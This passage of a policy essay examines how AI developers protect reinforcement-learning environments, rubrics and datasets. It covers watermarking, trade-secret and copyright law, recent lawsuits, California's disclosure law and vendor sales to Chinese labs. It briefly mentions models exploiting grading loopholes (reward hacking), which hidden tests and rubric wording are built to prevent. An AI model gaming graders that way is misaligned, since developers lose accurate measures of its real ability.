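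Hosting also moves risk from the vendor to the developer, because the vendor can watch an unreleased model at work and measure where it fails. A break-in at a vendor that serves four developers could expose this information about all four, as well as the vendor's task files. The developers would also depend on the vendor to run thousands of environments at once without interruption.

LiteLLM's hosted customers escaped the malicious releases because they didn't install the package themselves. This is evidence about one kind of software attack, but little evidence about whether hosting keeps training tasks secret. Hosting looks most useful against a customer that might resell the files, and least useful when the vendor's own security is the weak point.

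### Marked records

An owner can give each recipient a slightly different copy of a document. If a copy leaks, the differences identify its source. Choosing between two wordings in each of 20 places produces 2^20, or about a million, versions, enough to give every contractor and customer their own. RAND includes watermarked documents at level 3 and planted false information, which security staff call a canary trap, at level 4.

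Marking the data works if the owner sees the leaked copy. A gang that publishes samples may provide one, but a competitor that trains a model in private won't. A thief can also have a language model rewrite every document, which would remove most marks based on wording. The owner must then look for traces in the competitor's model.

For RL tasks, the mark would have to affect what the model does. The owner could choose 20 situations with two equally good solutions and have the grader accept only one. If a competitor's model later prefers the marked solution in at least 18 of the 20, the probability of that happening by chance is:

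*(190 + 20 + 1) / 2^20 ≈ 1 in 5,000*

The three numbers are the counts of ways to get 18, 19 and 20 matches. The calculation assumes that an ordinary model would choose each solution half the time, which the owner would need to check on models that couldn't have trained on the tasks. The marks also make the grader reject good work in those situations, and the owner's own model learns an arbitrary preference.

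Even a clear result wouldn't prove that anyone stole the environment. The owner's model would show the same preferences, so a competitor that had trained on that model's outputs could have picked them up without seeing the tasks. To rule this out, the owner could keep some marked tasks out of its own training and use them only as bait. If a competitor's model showed the preferences those tasks teach, distillation from the owner's model wouldn't explain them, but the owner would have spent money on tasks that never improved its own model.

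## Can law and trade rules keep these assets from rivals?

Security measures can't stop every leak, so owners also rely on the courts. In the United States, trade-secret law gives the owner of confidential business information a claim against anyone who takes or uses it wrongfully, but not against a rival that bought the same tasks from the same vendor. American vendors openly do business with Chinese developers, and almost no American law restricts those sales.

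### What the owner of a trade secret must prove

Federal law defines a trade secret as information that has economic value because other people don't know it and can't easily find it out, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*. The owner must also have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. To win a case, the owner must show that the defendant acquired the secret by improper means, such as theft, bribery or breach of a confidentiality agreement, or disclosed or used it with reason to know that someone had obtained it that way.

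Trade secret law allows a competitor to develop the same information independently or to reverse-engineer it from a product it obtained lawfully. DeepSeek and Alibaba both built large collections of coding tasks from public software at about the same time. If half the tasks had been identical, neither company could have sued the other over the overlap. A patent would have given its owner a claim even against an independent inventor, but the owner would have had to publish the method.

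Beck Reed Riden says model weights and proprietary training methods can clearly be trade secrets, but is less sure whether the answers a model gives to outside users can be. A developer therefore has a weaker trade-secret claim against a rival that distils its model than against one that steals its environments, even if both rivals gain the same ability.

### Applying the test to environments, rubrics and datasets

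A private environment suite should usually qualify as a trade secret, since developers pay several times the normal price to keep one from their rivals. The owner's difficulty is identifying which parts are secret, because most of a coding environment is public software. The secret parts are the task descriptions, the hidden tests, the safeguards against reward hacking and the choice of tasks. If a capable model can generate equivalent tasks for a few cents each, a defendant can argue that anyone could easily have obtained them. That argument is weaker against tasks that took experts months to write.

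A vendor can sell a suite to several developers without losing trade-secret protection, as long as each one agrees to keep it confidential. The contracts also have to forbid reverse engineering, because trade-secret law otherwise lets the customer of a hosted environment write its own grader from what it sees there. A third company that ends up with the files isn't bound by a contract it didn't sign, and is liable only if it had reason to know that someone had broken a promise.

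Rubrics are short enough for a judge to read in full, but much of what they contain is ordinary professional knowledge. For example, any experienced litigator would check a memo for the filing deadline. A lawyer who writes rubrics for one vendor can use the same general skill to write similar ones for another, and the first vendor can't stop this. The first vendor's claim is strongest for details that took testing to discover, such as wording that closes a loophole the model had been exploiting.

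Copying is easiest to prove for a dataset, because two collections wouldn't contain the same invented names and typing errors by chance. It may be harder to prove that the owner took reasonable steps to protect the data, because an order that passes through layers of subcontractors reaches many people who may not have signed a confidentiality agreement. A break-in like the one at Mercor doesn't by itself mean that a vendor was careless. If the hackers publish the files and they become widely known, the owner can still sue the hackers, but later users can argue that the files are no longer secret.

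### Proving that a rival used the copy

Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* asks how a developer could prove that a competitor had used stolen material in a model. Nobody can read a list of training tasks from a model's weights. Marked records might provide a clue. The competitor's training logs would be much better evidence, and a court can order the competitor to hand them over, but the developer's complaint must first survive a motion to dismiss.

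This is difficult in California, where many of the companies are. An article on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' commentary, cites a 2010 state ruling, *Silvaco v. Intel*, that possessing a trade secret without using it isn't misappropriation. Federal courts in the region likewise expect a complaint to give specific facts about use. These rules protect an employer whose new hire has kept stolen files on a personal laptop, but not a hacker, because taking the files is itself unlawful.

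In *Silvaco*, the court held that Intel had not used another company's secrets by running software that allegedly contained them, because Intel had never seen the source code. By the same reasoning, a business that pays to use a model trained on stolen tasks probably isn't using the tasks, so their owner would have to sue the developer that trained the model.

### The lawsuits so far

xAI, which develops the Grok models, accused OpenAI of hiring its employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. It had already sued one former engineer separately in August 2025. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026) quotes her order: "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself." She accepted that the employees might have stolen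 something but found no facts indicating that OpenAI had induced them to do it.

xAI rewrote its complaint and lost again on 15 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), Lin held that asking a new hire to talk about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft, and she did not let xAI amend the complaint again. xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, as MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports.

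If the ruling stands, it leaves a gap in legal protection where these assets leak most easily. The security experts RAND consulted worried most about people who carry knowledge out in their heads. An engineer who explains at a new job how a former employer graded legal memos may be breaking a promise, but the former employer has no case against the new employer without evidence of that company's own conduct, such as a message asking for a file. It can still sue the engineer, who probably couldn't pay what a training programme is worth.

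Scale AI's suit against Mercor alleges more about the defendant company's own conduct than xAI's did. Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025) summarises the complaint, which Scale filed in San Francisco on 3 September 2025. Scale alleges that Eugene Ling, its former head of engagement management, downloaded more than 100 customer strategy documents and other files to a personal Google Drive while he was in contact with Mercor. It also alleges that Ling met Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, while still working at Scale, and that other Mercor employees discussed Scale's strategies and products with him. A court has yet to test these allegations. Law360's case page, *Scale AI, Inc. v. Mercor.io Corporation et al* (2025), lists no coverage after the week Scale filed the suit.

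According to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025), the files included strategies for a large customer. Scale's complaint is therefore about what a developer wants to buy and how a vendor plans to sell it. Neither this suit nor xAI's depends on a claim that someone stole an environment or rubric, so the arguments about how the law treats those assets remain largely untested.

Court proceedings can also be too slow to protect hard tasks while they are useful. If the evidence is strong, a judge can order someone within days to stop using stolen files, but a full case can take years, and the tasks may become too easy for a leading developer's model within months. Damages might still deter a company with assets in the United States, but a foreign developer with no assets there could ignore the judgment.

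### Copyright and the European database right

Copyright protects a task's text, a grader's code and a simulated company's invented emails, but not the idea of testing an agent on refund decisions or a method of preventing reward hacking. A thief could therefore have a language model rewrite the material, and the new version would keep most of the original's usefulness. American copyright also requires a human author, which probably excludes much of what data-generation pipelines produce.

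Unlike trade-secret protection, copyright survives publication, so an owner whose dataset has appeared online can still demand that websites remove it. Training on the copy may still be lawful. In a 2025 case against Anthropic, a federal judge treated training on books as fair use, but not the company's keeping of a library of pirated copies. Under that reasoning, a thief would be liable for the copy of the dataset but perhaps not for the model trained on it.

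The European Union has a separate right for databases, which lasts 15 years and lets the maker stop others from extracting a substantial part. It protects investment in collecting, checking or presenting existing material, and the EU's highest court has held that investment in creating new data doesn't count. A well-checked collection of public code changes might qualify, but tasks experts wrote from scratch probably wouldn't. The maker must also be based in the EU, so American vendors generally can't claim the right.

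### California's disclosure law

Vendors try to keep training data secret, but a California law, AB 2013, requires developers to describe theirs publicly. It applies to generative AI systems that Californians can use (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). The description must include where the data came from, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information (Tech Newsday, *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, 2026).

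xAI sued to block the law two days before the end of 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). On 5 March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law during the case. One of xAI's arguments was that the state would be taking its property. To succeed, the company had to show that the information it would have to disclose was a trade secret, as PPC Land, a marketing news site, explains. The judge accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets but criticised xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals", in words that Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes from the order.

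A company that wants a court to protect its datasets therefore has to say which information is secret and why, as it would in a suit against a thief. That was probably hard for xAI because California's law requires so little detail. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the law requires high-level summaries and doesn't expressly require a searchable list of individual works. Nobody could rebuild an environment from a statement that a developer licensed simulated legal work. A summary that named the vendor would help competitors more, because they could approach the same vendor, but journalists have already reported many of these relationships.

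xAI also argues that the law is too vague and that it violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak. The outcome may depend on how strictly the appeals court reviews that second claim. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for the company could also endanger laws that require developers to disclose safety information. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI at a hearing on 18 November, Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports. By 28 November they had not published a decision, according to Popular AI.

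### American vendors' sales to China

None of these laws stops a developer from buying what it might otherwise steal. In August 2026, *Forbes* reported that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, *Forbes* got the figure from two entrepreneurs in the business, who based it on market estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that the figure covers data-labelling services in general and that *Forbes* gave no separate figure for RL environments.

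The average would be about $83 million per developer. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, estimated that each leading AI developer spends roughly $1 billion a year on such services, twelve times as much. If both estimates are about right, the Chinese developers either buy far less than their American competitors or buy cheaper services.

In November, ChinaTalk named nine vendors with some connection to Chinese developers' work. The evidence varies from one vendor to another, and EconoTimes cautions that the list doesn't establish that all nine sold RL environments. Between them, *Forbes*, ChinaTalk and SemiAnalysis have reported the following:

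| Vendor | Reported Chinese customers | Reported size of the business |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Alibaba, for software-engineering environments | About 2% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 |
| AfterQuery | Not specified | At least $50 million a year, about half of its revenue |
| Surge AI | Tencent, Moonshot, Z.ai | Not reported |
| Turing | Not specified | Not reported |
| Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint, Invisible | Not specified | Not reported |

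These figures account for only a small part of the $500 million. Two per cent of Mercor's revenue is at most about $40 million a year, even at its June rate. Adding AfterQuery's $50 million brings the total to $90 million, or 18% of the estimate. Surge, Turing and the smaller vendors would have to account for the other $410 million. Surge is large enough to account for a good part of that, but the entrepreneurs' estimate may also be too high.

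Some of the contracts are for "off-the-shelf" datasets, which a vendor can sell to many customers, according to *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, an account of the investigation in the Bosnian edition of Forbes. This fits the earlier reports that Chinese developers buy the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI. ChinaTalk also quotes Surge's website, which advertises environments "built by the same experts behind our frontier-lab work". A developer with an exclusive contract can stop Surge from reselling its files but would struggle to claim ownership of what those experts learned.

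Roko's Basilisk reports that Mercor, AfterQuery and Surge did not deny doing business with Chinese developers. Mercor declined to comment, and the other two said they don't disclose customers. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 to reach more customers there, including Chinese developers, according to two people who spoke to The Information for *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. It has hired a manager for the region. Mercor apparently doesn't expect a ban soon, or thinks the rest of Asia would justify the office anyway.

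### What the sales reveal about transfer

A purchase is better evidence of how well these assets transfer than a theft would be, because buyer and seller both want the files to work. The most specific evidence comes from Mercor itself. In a September 2026 guide described by EconoTimes, the company reported training Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open-weight Alibaba model, on 1,928 tasks written by specialists. On a separate set of 480 tasks, the model's first-attempt success rate rose from 16.11% to 27.29%, a gain of about 54 tasks.

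Mercor's tasks therefore improved a Chinese company's model on work that was not in the training set. However, Mercor ran the test to promote its own product, and the test tasks may closely resemble the training tasks. The guide also doesn't mention a sale to Alibaba. Still, Chinese developers drop vendors whose data doesn't help, so the American data they keep spending large sums on probably improves their models.

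It is much less certain how much of a leading Chinese model's ability comes from these purchases. SemiAnalysis believes that environments from Surge played a major role in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. But a data vendor told Huxiu that Moonshot rarely buys outside data. Both could be true if Moonshot bought a few important environments in 2025 and has made its own since. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, writes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models. If the vendor is right about Moonshot's recent practice, that success is evidence against the idea that Chinese developers depend on American data.

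The gap between American and Chinese models doesn't show how much Chinese developers have gained from buying American RL environments. In testimony to a House committee, Mahmood (2026) cited an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, before the market for RL environments took off. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* later put the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests. A difference of only half a month perhaps suggests that American environments didn't transform Chinese models. But American developers were also spending more on environments, so Chinese developers might have fallen further behind without the purchases.

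Chinese developers have several ways to keep up besides buying environments. Some have trained on the outputs of American models, on a large scale if Anthropic's accusations are correct. They also use American chips, and 80,000 Hours argues that they couldn't keep pace without those chips. Their own research helps too. DeepSeek became famous for getting more out of fewer chips, and more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China. The gap between American and Chinese models could therefore stay stable whether purchased environments contribute a lot or very little.

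Purchases could make the gap look smaller than it is. A developer that spent a larger share of its budget than its rivals did on material resembling well-known tests would seem to be catching up faster than it was.

The lag helps explain why old American products sell in China, since tasks that have become too easy for the leading models can still be useful for weaker ones. A vendor's American customers may not object to these sales, even though the sales reduce their lead.

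### Proposals to restrict the sales

Dagher makes the most detailed case for a ban. He argues that good training data is the scarcest ingredient of AI and that American vendors dominate the market for it, with four companies holding more than 75% by one industry count. He points out that even if Chinese developers could make the same data themselves, they would have to use scarce computing power and labour to do it. He compares the ban to the controls on chips, which raise China's costs even though smugglers get some chips through.

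Existing rules barely restrict trade in these assets. The Justice Department's Data Security Program, in force since April 2025, bars or restricts bulk sales of Americans' personal data to China and several other countries. It excludes data that doesn't relate to an individual, such as trade secrets. Records of real people's work might still be covered if they identify enough Americans, but the records of an invented pillow company wouldn't be. In November, ChinaTalk found that almost every sale was still permitted.

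Dagher proposes that the president declare a new emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind that programme. The Justice Department would then ban sales to listed Chinese developers. For other customers, a vendor would have to find out who owned the buyer and what it planned to train. He expects enforcement to be manageable because the vendors have only a handful of well-known customers. Whistleblowers could also claim 10% to 30% of penalties, which might lead some of the tens of thousands of contractors who see the work to report violations.

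The emergency law has an exception for "informational materials", such as books and films. To avoid this exception and free-speech objections, Dagher would restrict only data supplied as a service to a customer's specifications. Public datasets would stay legal. Off-the-shelf datasets fit neither category, because vendors don't make them for one customer or offer them to the general public. Covering them would make the rule easier to challenge in court, but leaving them out would miss some of the products that Chinese developers reportedly buy.

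Other proposals are more limited. Hovde wants the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers American export controls, to monitor the data vendors and foreign investment in them. Monitoring alone would not prevent sales, but it could replace the $500 million estimate with an actual count. Consumer Action for a Strong Economy (CASE), a free-market advocacy group, published a report titled *American AI Advantage Is for Sale*. According to the conservative news site Townhall, the report calls for restrictions on advanced proprietary training products, particularly for buyers with military or Communist Party links, but would exempt public research, ordinary business information and open academic datasets.

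CASE also wants federal contractors that do sensitive AI work to disclose their Chinese customers. Surge has worked for the US Air Force and Army, and *Forbes* reported that it also supplies Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. Tencent disputes the listing. The *New York Post* reported that Michael McCaul, a former chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, warned that vendors must stop working for China if they want government contracts, according to Global Times' *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety*.

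McCaul's condition would need no new definition of training data, but it would affect vendors unevenly. Mercor would give up about 2% of its revenue to comply, and AfterQuery about half. AfterQuery would therefore do better to keep its Chinese customers unless it had very large government contracts.

### Substitutes and the problem of drawing a line

A ban would achieve less if Chinese developers could buy similar data elsewhere. Palazzolo of The Information reports that Appen, an Australian company and one of the oldest in the industry, increasingly serves Chinese developers. For *The race to create AI applications is creating demand for training data*, Feng and Cao (2025) visited the Canadian company Sapien AI in Shenyang, a north-eastern Chinese city that offers data companies cheap loans and office space. They also interviewed the founder of Toloka, a company registered in Amsterdam that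 makes datasets for advanced science and engineering. An American rule wouldn't automatically bind these companies.

China's own vendors are growing fast too. Huxiu reports that UniPat, less than a year old, was negotiating a $300 million investment at a $2.5 billion valuation, with Alibaba rumoured to be the lead investor. UniPat has published 3,213 expert cases in medicine, finance and law, each with about 22 grading criteria, and a test in which models carry out 106 jobs in 23 business applications. Another start-up, Humanlaya, looks for the records of bankrupt companies that had about 100 employees, to reconstruct their offices for training.

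Dagher considers China's data industry underdeveloped. He cites Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who toured Chinese developers in the spring of 2026 and found "almost no data industry" comparable to the American one. Huxiu's article appeared in November, after several months of heavy investment, so the two accounts may describe different stages of the same expansion. Huxiu puts China six months to a year behind Silicon Valley. If so, a ban would probably have its largest effect in the first year, and it would also give Chinese vendors a protected market in which to grow. But a valuation isn't evidence of quality, and Chinese buyers have had plenty of trouble with bad data from local suppliers.

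*Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, argues that cutting these ties would fragment the industry, raise costs for everyone and make American companies look unreliable to foreign customers. It also claims that American restrictions strengthen China's drive for self-reliance. The Chinese government has an obvious interest in both claims, though the growth of UniPat and its competitors gives the second some support. According to Trivium China, officials led by the commerce ministry have reportedly talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about China's own limits on transferring training data and model weights abroad. Feng and Cao reported in 2025 that bulk exports of data already needed regulators' approval.

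ChinaTalk worries about models gaining dangerous skills, no matter who is ahead. It says coding environments could help a model find and exploit software weaknesses, and biology tasks could help with gene synthesis or weapons design. EconoTimes notes that ChinaTalk's investigation didn't establish that any reported sale covered these subjects. But according to Roko's Basilisk, Tencent had prepared a request for training data that included cybersecurity and self-improving AI.

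A rule limited to dangerous subjects wouldn't cover slide-making or bookkeeping, but officials would have to decide which tasks count as dangerous. A model that learns to repair a security hole has to understand the hole, but ChinaTalk itself cautions that coding practice doesn't necessarily make a model good at attacks. The rule would also be easy to get around in cybersecurity, where Xiaomi built its tasks from public bug reports and didn't need a vendor. A restriction might work better for laboratory biology, where more of the useful knowledge is in specialists' heads and fewer tasks have public answers.

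Dagher prefers to start by listing buyers because this avoids judging each task. A list would restrict harmless data as well as dangerous data, and the listed companies could try to buy through intermediaries. A vendor might recognise Tencent under another name from the size and content of an order, but would be less likely to do so if a small start-up ordered a few thousand accounting tasks on Tencent's behalf.
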